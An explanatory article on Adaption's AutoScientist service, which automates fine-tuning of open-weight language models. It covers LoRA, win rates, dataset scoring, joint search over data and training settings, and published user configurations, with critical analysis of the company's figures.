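# AutoScientist, Adaption's tool for automating AI model training

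## What did Adaption launch?

AutoScientist is an online service that trains existing AI models for particular jobs and chooses the training data and settings automatically. Adaption, a startup in San Francisco, launched it on 13 May 2026. The user supplies a dataset, for example a few thousand medical questions with answers, and a description of how the finished model should behave. The service reworks the data, trains a model on it, tests the result, changes the data and settings, and repeats the cycle. The user can then download the model's weights, which are the numbers in a neural network that determine its output, and run the model on any suitable hardware.

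Each AutoScientist run starts from an open-weight base model, such as one of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights so that others can download them and train the model further. This further training, on examples of a particular task or behaviour, is called fine-tuning. Engineers have done it by hand for years, but doing it well takes experience, mainly because the right settings vary with the model and dataset. Adaption is selling software that takes over that part of the work.

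*Adaption*, a profile of the company by the conference organiser AI Engineer, lists enterprises, startups and research teams as the intended users, especially those whose language or subject general-purpose models serve poorly. Users can operate AutoScientist through a web dashboard or connect their own software to it through a programming interface. In *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, a conference talk given about four weeks after the launch, Adaption's chief executive, Sara Hooker (2026), reported particularly strong interest from medicine and science, along with demand from law and coding. She also said that the team had chosen to cover 242 languages from the first day, though this does not imply that the models work equally well in all of them.

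Two research systems have names easily confused with AutoScientist. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents Sakana AI's The AI Scientist as a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes complete papers. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built Harvard's AutoScientists, a decentralized team of AI agents for long-running scientific experiments, which they describe in *AutoScientists*.

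### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model begins as a network with random weights. In pretraining, its developer feeds it a very large amount of text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how wrong the model was. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

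Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, the training software computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

In the Fortune article *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, Kahn (2026) compared the procedure to a blindfolded hiker feeling for the bottom of a valley in small steps. The learning rate sets the length of each step. If it is too high, the weights overshoot and training can become unstable, and if it is too low, the run ends before the model has changed enough to be useful.

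Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months and a lot of computing power. Fine-tuning uses the same mechanism on much less data. Kahn says it usually takes thousands or tens of thousands of examples and can still cost millions of dollars in some cases.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example contains a prompt and a good answer, and the model learns to reproduce the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which are scored by a program, a person or another model, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't need good answers in advance, but it does need a reliable way to recognise them. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but there is no equivalent check for whether a letter to a patient is clear and kind. Hooker put particular emphasis on tasks that, like the letter, have no automatic test.

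An epoch is one full pass over the training data. With 10,000 examples in batches of 50, one epoch consists of 200 weight updates, and three epochs make 600. More epochs give the model more opportunity to learn the general pattern in the data, but also to memorise individual examples. A model that memorises examples is overfitting, which means it performs well on the examples it has seen and worse on new ones. Engineers check for overfitting with a held-out test set of examples used only for measurement. The typical sign is that the loss keeps falling on the training examples while it rises on the held-out ones.

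Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model had before fine-tuning, is harder to spot. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Training that improves a model's answers on contract law may worsen its arithmetic or its Spanish. A held-out test set of only contract law questions would not reveal this, since the model's answers to those questions have improved.

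The data and the training settings interact. A small, repetitive dataset leads to overfitting after fewer epochs than a large, varied one, so an engineer who cleans or extends a dataset may need to choose the number of epochs again. For this reason, Adaption's central technical idea, joint optimization, is to search for the data and the training recipe (the settings of the run) together.

### LoRA

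Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources: it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning would train all 16.8 million. LoRA freezes this matrix, W, and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

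adapted matrix = W + B × A

B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The number 16 is the rank, which the engineer chooses. Each thin matrix holds 65,536 numbers, so the run trains 131,072 in total, or 1/128 of the original count (about 0.8%). Multiplying B by A gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so LoRA can shift every entry of W, but not independently, because every change has to be a combination of 16 patterns. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires training more weights. Rank 32, for example, doubles the number to 262,144. B usually starts filled with zeros, which makes B × A zero too, so the run begins from the exact behaviour of the base model.

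The saving is largest in memory. Common training software stores three extra numbers for each weight it trains, namely the gradient and two running averages of past gradients. For this matrix, that is about 50 million extra numbers under full fine-tuning, against about 393,000 under LoRA at rank 16. The saving in computation is much smaller because every training example still has to pass through the frozen matrix, which also has to stay in memory.

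With LoRA, the user may download only a small adapter file, which does nothing without its base model. FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, hosts a description of one healthcare model built with Adaption's tools. According to the loading instructions there, the user first loads a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters (weights) and then adds the adapter. Because the base model is open-weight, the user can obtain both parts and does not depend on Adaption to keep the model running.

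### Win rate

Adaption uses the win rate to measure whether the new model is better than the old one, since neither a falling loss nor a small adapter file shows this. The base model and the adapted (fine-tuned) model answer the same held-out prompts, and a judge model, itself a language model, picks the better answer to each. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the adapted model wins. FriendliAI also hosts a description of another user's model with a win rate of 52.56%, which the user explains as about 53 wins in every 100 comparisons.

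If there are no ties, a model with a 50% win rate against its base model is no better than the base. Adaption has published win rates of 48% and 64%, one below that level and one above. A 64% win rate equals 16 wins for every 9 losses.

Win rate suits work that no program can check, since the judge only has to prefer one answer to another. But it is a relative measure, so a model with a high win rate over a weak base model may still give poor answers. Two win rates are also not directly comparable if the base models or test prompts differ. Chance matters too when the test set is small. With 100 independent comparisons between two equally good models, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a win rate of 53% could easily occur by chance.

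### The company and its bet

Hooker founded Adaption in 2025 with Sudip Roy, its chief technology officer. Both came from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. According to BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*, Hooker was head of Cohere Labs, the company's research division, and Roy was senior director of inference, which means running models after they are trained. Hooker had previously worked at Google DeepMind.

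In February 2026 Adaption, then called Adaption Labs, announced $50 million in seed funding. Emergence Capital Partners led the round, and Kahn lists Mozilla Ventures, Fifty Years, Threshold Ventures, Alpha Intelligence Capital, E14 Fund and Neo as the other participants. Adaption declined to disclose its valuation. Emergence's profile of the company, *Adaption*, describes it as a research lab for continual learning, which means learning that continues after a model is in use.

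The investment was a bet against the view that the best way to improve AI is to make models larger and train them on more data. Hooker had argued against that view for years. In a 2020 paper, "The Hardware Lottery", she proposed that ideas in AI often succeed because they fit the available hardware rather than because they are better. A later paper, "On the Slow Death of Scaling", argued that a small model can beat a far larger one if its developers train it better. At Cohere, according to Kahn, she advocated for Aya, a project in which 3,000 computer scientists from 119 countries built relatively compact models for dozens of languages that the leading models handled badly. Aya is probably the closest precedent for AutoScientist, because it also relied on careful work with data and training to make up for its models' smaller size.

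AutoScientist is nonetheless a somewhat surprising first step from the company that Hooker described in February. She told Kahn then that she wanted models to learn continuously without expensive retraining or fine-tuning, and she outlined "gradient-free" methods that change a model's behaviour while it is answering, without changing its weights. One of these, on-the-fly merging, chooses among small, separately trained adapters to suit the question. Another, dynamic decoding, alters the probabilities from which the model picks its next words. AutoScientist, released three months later, makes fine-tuning easier rather than replacing it. The two projects could fit together, since LoRA runs produce the kind of adapters that on-the-fly merging needs. For now, though, a model trained with AutoScientist stops learning when the training run ends.

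The company organises its research into adaptive data, adaptive intelligence and adaptive interfaces. AutoScientist builds mostly on adaptive data. Adaptive intelligence concerns varying the amount of computation a system uses with the difficulty of the problem, and Hooker described it in her talk as the next extension.

### Releases in 2026

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Together AI's fine-tuning service becomes available inside Adaptive Data, Adaption's tool for preparing datasets |
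| 13 May | Adaption launches AutoScientist, with 30 days of free use |
| 5 June | Adaption announces a challenge in which outside users train and submit models |
| 10 June | Adaption releases Tiny AutoScientist, for models under 10 billion parameters |
| 3 September | Adaption releases Invent a Dataset |

Many of AutoScientist's components were in place before the launch. Together AI (2026) described the April integration between Adaptive Data and its own platform, which rents out computing power for training and running open models. A user improved a dataset in Adaptive Data, then started a fine-tuning run on Together's machines, with optimized settings as a starting point. The platform displayed the loss and learning rate during the run, then tested the new model and showed the results, including the win rate. It supported both LoRA and full fine-tuning, including for some models with more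 than 100 billion parameters. Each run was a single pass, so if the result was disappointing, the user had to work out whether the data or the settings were at fault. AutoScientist automated this step by using the test result to decide what to change and then training again.

The free period was meant to remove the cost of hardware as an obstacle. Hooker told her audience that Adaption was providing free processors during the beta, but she did not promise that this would last. She was answering a question about whether the company would open-source its model settings, and she did not commit to that either. Customers can therefore take away the model that AutoScientist produces, but Adaption keeps the search procedure that found it.

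Hooker has called AutoScientist a "game-changer", and Adaption presents it as a way to bring frontier training outside the large labs. Both are the company's claims about its own product. Adaption also provided figures, relayed by AI Engineer, from a pilot with AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. Adaptive Data generated about 750,000 training samples in five Southeast Asian languages or regional variants within a month, and AutoScientist saved engineers 56 hours of work on choosing training settings. That is about a week and a half of work for one person, which is a useful saving for a small team, but it doesn't show whether the resulting models were better than the ones the engineers would have trained themselves.

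The two later releases reduce the hardware and data that users need. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single high-end graphics card, so people without access to a data centre can use the models that Tiny AutoScientist covers. Invent a Dataset is for users who have a goal but no examples to upload.

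## How does it rework the training data?

AutoScientist uses an older tool, Adaptive Data, for the data half of its work. Adaption's announcements list most of the steps, and its programming interface shows how a run proceeds. The evidence that the system removes duplicates comes from one user's account. Datasets that users have published give a fair idea of how it rewrites examples, but only by inference.

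### From upload to export

A run starts from a table of examples. According to *Adaption Labs Datasets API*, API Evangelist's catalogue entry on the company's programming interface, the user can upload the table as a file or import it from the dataset-sharing websites Hugging Face or Kaggle. The user then maps the columns, for instance marking one as the prompt and another as the answer. Together AI lists analysis of the dataset's structure first among the tool's functions. Finished datasets come with a card that gives their subject, language and tone, so the analysis probably covers these too.

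A duplicated example has more influence on the model than the user intended, and a copy that ends up in the held-out test set makes the result look better than it is. *autoscientist-toolcaller*, a Hugging Face page by pandeyankit84 about teaching models when to use software tools, lists deduplication among the Adaptive Data options used for the dataset, along with reasoning traces, which are written-out steps of working.

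The system also rewrites the examples. In *adaption bdl framework*, a public dataset that appears to be Adaptive Data output, many of the "enhanced" prompts assign the model a role, such as ecological risk analyst, then supply background and prescribe headings for the answer. Others are short, such as a question about the typical characteristics of Siamese cats. Some datasets pair a preferred answer with a rejected one for preference training, which teaches the model to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.

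Users can set rules for the new text through a feature called Blueprint. Adaption's announcement *Beyond Text* (2 June 2026) lists tone, length, safety thresholds and custom content policies as properties the system enforces on every example. The user pandeyankit84 used Blueprint to require that each answer call a tool, refuse, or ask for clarification. Adaption did not explain in the announcement how the system enforces these rules. A program can check length by counting words, but checking tone probably takes another model.

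Another feature, Expand Your World, extends a dataset into as many as 242 languages and local variants. Since June, Adaptive Data has also accepted images with accompanying questions, captions or labels. For these datasets, Expand Your World works on the accompanying text.

The system scores the result at the end of a run. API Evangelist's *Adaption Datasets API* lists separate commands for fetching this evaluation, downloading the dataset and publishing it to Hugging Face or Kaggle.

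### Scores, grades and percentiles

Adaptive Data scores a dataset before and after reworking it. In the largest run on pandeyankit84's page, which covered 5,133 rows, the score rose from 7.0 to 8.1. The relative gain is the increase divided by the starting score:

(8.1 − 7.0) / 7.0 = 0.157, or 15.7%

The letter grade rose from C to B. An earlier run on 250 rows ended at 8.8, also a B. If the letters follow fixed cut-offs, B starts between 7.0 and 8.1, and A starts above 8.8.

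Answer quality alone rose from 6.92 to 9.1, a gain of 31.5%. The overall gain was only half as large, which would make sense if the overall score were a simple average of prompt and answer quality and prompt quality stayed at about 7.1. That formula is an inference from the numbers.

The percentile rose from 8.4 to 31.5. If the percentile has its usual meaning, about two thirds of the comparison datasets still scored at least as well after the run. The page does not identify those datasets.

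*Invent a Dataset* (Singh, Djurisic and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Adaption researchers, is the best public guide to what such scores reward. It used a judge model to grade prompts and answers from 0 to 10. Under its rubric, an accurate answer that covers the main points but lacks depth gets 3 to 5, and higher scores require fuller coverage with caveats and edge cases. Prompts that assign a role and anticipate difficulties can reach 9 or 10. The judge makes allowances when the user asked for a short text, and it lowers scores for padding. Adaptive Data may use a different rubric, but its rewritten prompts, which have roles and headings, are the kind that would score well under this one.

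A public dataset of ten rows, *adaption integer identity pairs*, shows how poorly a score can reflect usefulness. In the original, the prompt and the answer were the same six-digit number, so a model could learn only to repeat the prompt. Adaptive Data turned the numbers into elaborate problems. In five rows, the solution to the new problem is the original number. For example, 558634 correctly became the number of seconds in 6 days, 11 hours, 10 minutes and 34 seconds. But the preferred and rejected answers in those rows are identical, which makes them useless for preference training. In the other five, the preferred answer no longer contains the original number. One of these problems is to find a sequence number in a ledger that nobody supplied, and the preferred answer is an invented number, 847291.

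This dataset received a B and a quality gain of 700%, which means its score rose eightfold. If the scale ends at 10, the starting score was at most 1.25. This is an extreme case because the original had almost nothing to improve, but the score still rose while the original task disappeared. Size may not affect the grade much either, since *adaption_ambassadors_program*, a dataset with a single row, received an A.

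A better dataset score therefore does not show that a model improved. The score is a rating of the text in the dataset, and only a test of the trained model can show what the model learned from it. pandeyankit84 presents the 15.7% as a grade for the dataset, not as model accuracy. The page had no trained weights at that point, so there was no accuracy to report. For one healthcare model, the data improved on Adaption's scale while the model's win rate fell.

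### The 82% and 67% figures

Adaption reports that Adaptive Data raises the quality of datasets by 82% on average. This figure does not measure the performance of models trained on them. In April, Together AI said the figure came from early deployments, and in June, Adaption said it covered text and documents across 242 languages. Neither company's announcement includes the number of datasets, their starting scores or the averaging method.

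These details matter because relative gains depend on the starting point. If the scale ends at 10, a dataset that starts at 7.0 can gain at most 43%, and only one that starts below 5.5 can gain 82%. A few very poor datasets can also dominate the average. If nine datasets gained 13% each and a tenth gained 700%, the average would be about 82%.

The 67% figure is an average win rate on five vision datasets covering charts, finance, captioning, numerical questions and spatial questions. Adaption attributes the win rate to "adapted data" but does not specify whether the judge compared the examples or the answers of models trained on them. The figure is evidence that the models improved only if the judge compared their answers; otherwise it is another measure of data quality. The announcement also leaves out the baseline, the judge and the number of comparisons, so readers cannot work out a margin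 of error.

### What synthetic data can add and remove

Synthetic data is training material that a program or model generates. AI Engineer's *Synthetic Data* argues that it is useful when it gives a dataset information it lacks, not just more volume. Rewriting can make a hurried, cryptic answer clear. Extending a dataset can fill gaps, for example by adding questions about children to a medical dataset that covers only adults.

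The case for it is strongest where a program can check the result. In April 2026 NVIDIA described a synthetic dataset for teaching models to turn questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. A language model generated the examples in three stages, programs validated the code, and a judge scored it. Training on the data raised the score of NVIDIA's Nemotron Super model on BIRD, a benchmark for this skill, from 26.77 to 41.80. That is a gain in the model's ability rather than in a grade given to the dataset. Much of the text that Adaptive Data rewrites, such as marketing copy or general advice, has no comparable check.

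Without one, mistakes can pass from the model that writes the data to the model that learns from it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists biases and capability limits among the things the trained model inherits this way. Rewriting can also turn sound data into poor examples. One prompt in *adaption coevolution hp mapping* contains the word "coevolution", the unlabeled figures 0.48, 0.62 and 0.73, and a request to interpret the values. The numbers presumably had a meaning in the original table. Without it, the answer must be a guess or a refusal, and a model trained on guesses may learn to guess.

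Synthetic data also tends to be repetitive. When Singh and colleagues asked five leading models for datasets, between 6% and 19% of the prompts were exact duplicates. The examples had almost no variety when the researchers requested them one at a time, probably because each request included no record of earlier examples. They also cite earlier research in which narrow synthetic data made models worse, and in which successive models trained on synthetic output gradually lost rare cases, known as model collapse. Adaptive Data starts from the user's own examples, which should limit the problem, but rewriting them all in a similar style could still remove some of the variety that real users bring.

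Judge models also create a risk that the win rate rises without the model becoming more useful. If the judge that scores the data gives higher scores for headings, caveats and thoroughness, the rewriting will probably add them. The trained model then learns that style, and a second judge with similar biases may rate its answers higher even if they are no more correct. Nobody has measured how much this effect contributes to Adaption's results, but the rubric gives reason to expect that it contributes something.

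### Invent a Dataset

With Invent a Dataset, the user describes the data they want, such as used car advertisements in Serbian with service histories and equipment packages, and receives a complete dataset. The dataset can contain prompts with answers or preference pairs. For now, the feature generates only text and cannot produce records of an AI agent using tools over several steps. In the main part of their report, Singh and colleagues describe the generator's inputs and outputs but not how it works. Adaption's licence allows customers to train commercial models on the output, which the terms of many proprietary models forbid.

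The researchers compared the generator with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They requested up to 20,000 examples for each of eight descriptions. The table gives averages for datasets of 5,000 examples and omits DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the least variety.

| Generator | Quality (0–10) | Relevance (0–10) | Invent a Dataset's lead in variety |
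|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a Dataset | 7.90 | 7.47 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.76 | 8.86 | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 6.73 | 8.66 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.26 | 7.51 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.13 | 7.11 | 29% |

Invent a Dataset led on quality and variety, and its lead in variety over GLM-5.3 grew from 17% at 2,000 examples to 37% at 20,000. It had no exact duplicates at the three sizes the researchers checked. A medical example from GPT-5.6 Sol asked for the warning signs of a heart attack, while one from Invent a Dataset described a 62-year-old man with a dry cough and 30 years of asbestos exposure and asked for a comparison of two possible diagnoses. Invent a Dataset was weaker on relevance, as Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 followed the user's description more closely. The comparison favoured Adaption somewhat, because the other models ran with reasoning switched off and an engineer using them would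 normally delete exact duplicates.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the data produced better models. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 medical examples from each of five generators, leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which served as the judge. For each held-out prompt, the judge ranked the answers of the base model and its five fine-tuned versions. With Llama-3.3-70B, the version trained on Invent a Dataset's examples ranked first on 54% of prompts, compared with 25% for the base model. With Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 41% and 21%.

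All the versions used the same training recipe, which AutoScientist had found using one of the medical datasets. The researchers do not say which one, but that dataset may have had an advantage over the others because the recipe was chosen for it.

The third model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a different result. The untouched base model came first on 44% of prompts, and the version trained on Invent a Dataset's examples came first on 38%. By this measure, a Qwen user would have done better to skip the fine-tuning, even though Invent a Dataset had the highest average quality score of the generators.

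## How does it choose a training recipe?

AutoScientist finds a recipe through repeated trials, using each test result to choose the data and settings for the next attempt. Adaption has described this cycle in general terms but has not published the algorithm that makes the choice. Some users have published the settings of their trained models, which show what a finished recipe contains.

### One cycle

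Suppose a user uploads 5,000 bookkeeping questions with answers and asks for a model that gives short, clear explanations. AutoScientist first proposes a version of the data and a recipe. It might use Adaptive Data to remove duplicates and shorten the answers, then choose LoRA at rank 16, with two epochs and a learning rate of 0.0001.

The training runs on hardware from Together AI. Under the April integration, users connected their Together account to Adaptive Data, and Together AI could estimate the cost of a job before it started. AutoScientist appears to rely on the same service. The loading code on the model page *adaption_chartsense_sft*, by the user Avinaash, fetches the base model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from Together's collection on Hugging Face. Judging by the file name, this copy stores each weight in four bits instead of the usual 16, which reduces the model's 109 billion weights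 from 218 gigabytes to about 55.

After training, Together's service runs the new model so the platform can measure its win rate. According to the model pages, the test uses held-out examples from the user's dataset and a broader set of prompts from the same field. The broader set matters because a model could learn the style of one bookkeeping dataset without getting better at bookkeeping.

AutoScientist then records the result and proposes another attempt. If the held-out loss rose during the second epoch, it would make sense to train for only one. If the judge preferred the base model's answers because they were shorter, the next version of the data could have shorter answers too. The published configurations contain one identifier for the job and another for the training experiment, which suggests that a job can include several experiments. For the model with a 52.56% win rate, the user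 reported completing all five allowed iterations and gave the win rate of the best saved version.

The cycle works towards a goal that the user defines, according to AI Engineer, and stops if the budget runs out. In the tests Hooker presented, it could also stop once the win rate passed 60%, which affects how to interpret Adaption's results.

### Choosing data and recipe together

The task can be written as a formula:

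choose D and r to maximize W(θ*(D, r))

D is the training data and r is the recipe. Training on D with r produces a set of weights, θ*, and W is the win rate of the model with those weights against the base model. AutoScientist can change D and r, but it can't set W directly. There is no practical way to calculate in advance how much one more epoch would raise W, so AutoScientist has to train and test a model to get each value of W.

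An engineer could split the problem in two, first finding the best data and then the best recipe for it. That takes fewer runs, but it can miss the best combination. The win rates in this invented example show how:

| | Raw data | Adapted data |
|---|---|---|
| Default recipe | 52% | 50% |
| Other recipe | 53% | 63% |

An engineer who chooses the dataset before the recipe compares the two datasets under the default recipe. The raw data gives a win rate of 52% and the adapted data 50%, so the engineer discards the adapted data. Switching to the other recipe then raises the win rate on the raw data to 53%. A joint search tries all four combinations and finds that the adapted data with the other recipe reaches 63%.

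This happens because the value of the adapted data depends on the recipe. Switching to it loses 2 points under the default recipe and gains 10 under the other. One simple explanation could be that the adapted answers are longer and more varied, so the model needs more epochs to learn from them than the default allows.

In this table, choosing the recipe first would also have worked. On the raw data, the other recipe has a win rate of 53%, against 52% for the default, and switching to the adapted data then raises it to 63%. But if the 53% were 51%, neither order would work. Starting from the raw data and the default recipe, changing only the data would lower the win rate to 50%, and changing only the recipe would lower it to 51%. The engineer would stop at 52% and miss the 63%, which requires changing both at once.

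A joint search can require many more training runs. Ten versions of the data and ten recipes make 100 combinations, while choosing the data first and then the recipe takes 19 runs. A joint search is therefore practical only if it can find a good combination without trying most of them.

Hooker attributes AutoScientist's gains to this kind of coupling. She says that besides having an agent generate data, the system had to control the data's quality and choose training settings in light of its changes to the data. She would like to extend the approach to the harness, the software that organises a model's interactions, because the best harness may also depend on the model.

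### How the search might work

Several well-known methods could choose the next attempt. The simplest is random search, which picks each combination of settings by chance from the allowed ranges. It needs no theory of how the settings interact, and the runs can all take place at the same time. If 5% of the possible combinations are good, the chance of finding at least one in n attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

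Five attempts give a 23% chance, and reaching 95% takes 59 attempts. Random search would therefore be a poor choice for a job with only five iterations, unless the allowed ranges already exclude most of the bad recipes.

Bayesian optimization uses earlier results to choose the next attempt. It fits a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run, to predict the win rate of untried recipes and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose it predicts 58% for one recipe, with an uncertainty of 1 point, and 55% for another, with an uncertainty of 4. A common rule scores each recipe by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. With a multiple of two, the scores are 60 and 63, so the search tries the second recipe, which has a lower predicted win rate but might turn out much better. It then uses the result to update its predictions for similar recipes. In *Ax*,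 Olson and colleagues present a platform of this kind that Meta uses at scale. They say such methods need substantially fewer trials than random search or grid search, which tries every combination on a fixed list.

Bayesian optimization works most naturally with numbers, such as the learning rate or the number of epochs. Changes to the data are harder to represent. A programmer can turn a fixed menu of options into switches, such as whether to remove duplicates, but an instruction to explain each tax rule with an example from a small shop has no obvious numerical value.

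A language-model agent can handle such instructions because it works with text. It could read the loss curves, the win rates and some of the answers that lost, then propose changes to the data and the settings together. It also has general knowledge about training from the text it learned from, so it wouldn't need to discover that a very high learning rate is risky. But nothing forces the agent to explore, so it may keep returning to familiar settings. Its stated reason for a change may also be wrong, even when the change helps.

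Hooker called AutoScientist's process an "agentic flow", so a language-model agent probably takes part. This doesn't show which search method Adaption uses, because an agent can make only the data decisions and leave the numerical settings to a Bayesian optimizer.

Any of these methods would also have to handle random error in the measured win rates. With 200 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points. A recipe that is truly 3 points better than another could easily score lower in a single test, which would steer the search toward the worse recipe. The highest of several scores also tends to be partly luck. If five recipes all produced models only as good as the base model, the best of their five measured win rates would still average about 54%. A fair final win rate therefore has to come from prompts that the search did not use to choose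 the winner.

According to Hooker, AutoScientist combines what it learns while adapting the dataset, knowledge of the subject, and experience from earlier work in the same domain. A new medical job might start from a recipe that worked on another medical dataset. This could reduce the number of attempts and save a lot of computing time, particularly under a limit of five iterations. But it could also keep the search close to old recipes when the new data needs something different.

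Engineers often have no such starting point. They typically work out the learning rate, batch size and other choices from scratch for each new model and dataset, according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) by Baseten, a company that runs and trains models for customers.

### Changing many settings at once

AutoScientist changes many settings at the same time. Hooker said human researchers are often cautious about doing this because it makes an experiment harder to interpret. She thinks their caution limits how many combinations they explore. She also pointed out that individual researchers tend to know a few model families well, while an automated search can cover more of them.

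A small invented example shows the loss of interpretability. A first attempt uses the original answers, rank 16, two epochs and a learning rate of 0.00005, and wins 52% of comparisons. A second attempt changes all four and wins 60%. Making or not making each change gives 16 possible combinations, and the search has tried only two, so the cause of the 8-point gain is unclear. The new answers may have produced the whole gain, or they may have added 12 points while the higher rank took away 4.

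To find out which of the four changes mattered, an engineer could undo one at a time, which takes four more runs. This can mislead, because if either a higher learning rate or a third epoch is enough to produce the gain, undoing just one of them leaves the win rate at 60%, and both look useless. For a complete answer, the engineer would need to test all 16 combinations of the changes.

Baseten took the opposite approach and varied one setting at a time. Its researchers used four datasets from real customers and models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, and tested both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They wanted to learn how the best learning rate and batch size depend on the model and the data, and whether one rule for choosing them works in all of these cases. An experiment like this can produce a rule that engineers apply without a new search, but varying one setting at a time could miss a combination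 like the one behind the 63% in the table above.

A company that only wants a good bookkeeping model may not care which change helped until it wants to move to a newer base model or add last year's records to the data, and has to work out which settings to keep. Knowing which change had which effect also matters if the model develops an unwanted behavior, such as giving confident answers about tax law in countries the dataset never covered. When there are several changes between one version and the next, an engineer can't easily tell which one caused it.

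### A published recipe, line by line

A user's Hugging Face page for the mathematics model *Adaptive Math 2* includes a full AutoScientist configuration. The base model is Llama 4 Scout, and the training data has 1,306 rows.

The page lists Scout at 17 billion parameters, while the configuration lists it at 109 billion. Both are right because Scout is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains groups of weights, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and uses about 17 billion for each token.

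The method is SFT with LoRA at rank 16. Alpha is 32. This setting controls how strongly the added matrices affect the model:

adapted matrix = W + (alpha / rank) × B × A

Here 32 / 16 = 2, so the model doubles the product of the two thin matrices before adding it. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, LoRA can match the performance of full fine-tuning when carefully configured, though people once thought it performed somewhat worse.

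Another line lists the parts of the model that receive added matrices. These include the attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, and the shared expert, which processes every token. The 16 specialised experts, which hold most of Scout's weights, are not on the list, so the run probably left them unchanged.

Training runs for five epochs of 1,306 examples each, or 6,530 examples counting repeats. The batch size is "max", meaning the largest the service allows, so the number of weight updates can't be calculated from the file. Batches of 32, for example, would give 41 updates per epoch and 205 in total.

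The learning rate climbs to a peak of 0.00005 over the first 3% of the run, which would be about six of those 205 updates. This warm-up avoids large steps while the added matrices are still untrained. The rate then falls linearly to a tenth of the peak, 0.000005, so that the last updates make only small adjustments.

Gradient clipping limits the damage from unusual examples by scaling down any gradient whose overall length exceeds 2. For example, the software multiplies a gradient of length 5 by 0.4. The configuration also excludes the prompts from the loss, so the model learns only to write answers. Weight decay and dropout, two common protections against overfitting, are off. Weight decay would pull the trained weights slightly towards zero at each update, and dropout would switch off random parts of the added matrices' input during training.

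The configuration records what AutoScientist chose but not why. Five epochs is fairly many for 1,306 examples, and AutoScientist may have chosen the low rank and learning rate to limit overfitting. They could also be default values that the search never changed. Other published configurations help a little here. Avinaash trained two models to work with charts, the second of which appears in *adaption_chartsense_sft_10k*. In *Finance Market Analysis*, huyxdang trained one on financial data.

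| Setting | *Adaptive Math 2* | Avinaash, first model | Avinaash, second model | huyxdang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Training rows | 1,306 | 30,769 | 24,072 | 48,127 |
| Rank / alpha | 16 / 32 | 64 / 128 | 16 / 32 | 16 / 32 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Epochs | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning rate decline | linear | cosine | cosine | cosine |
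| Warm-up | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Dropout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Gradient clipping | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A cosine decline follows a curve instead of a straight line, falling slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

Avinaash's Scout recipe has four times the rank and twice the learning rate of the other Scout recipe, and its model was trained on about 19 times as many examples, counting repeats. These differences are roughly what you would expect if AutoScientist fitted the recipe to the data, because a large dataset can support bigger changes to the model without overfitting.

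The two Llama 3.3 recipes, however, differ only in weight decay and dropout, even though one model was trained on charts and the other on finance. The same recipe may suit both because both datasets are large, or both searches may have started from the same default and changed little before they stopped. The pages do not include the failed attempts, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

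Some settings may not be part of the search. Alpha is twice the rank in all four configurations, and the batch size is always "max". Most other values are round numbers. A Bayesian optimizer that searches a continuous range would typically suggest a learning rate like 0.0000731. The round values therefore fit better with an agent or a fixed list of options, although an optimizer could also round its suggestions.

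### Supervised fine-tuning only, so far

In its May 2026 launch post, Adaption also mentioned reinforcement learning and alignment, which is training that brings a model's behaviour closer to what people want. Hooker described a loop that runs from data through to alignment. The known public configurations, including the four above, show only SFT, though Adaption may use the other methods internally or for customers who don't publish their models.

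SFT lowers the loss on the answers in the dataset, whether or not a judge would prefer them in a comparison. The judge's preferences affect the model only indirectly, when AutoScientist uses the win rate to choose new data or settings. With reinforcement learning, the judge could score the model's own answers during training, and each score could change the weights. The model would get far more feedback than one win rate per run, but it would also have more opportunity to learn whatever the judge happens to prefer.

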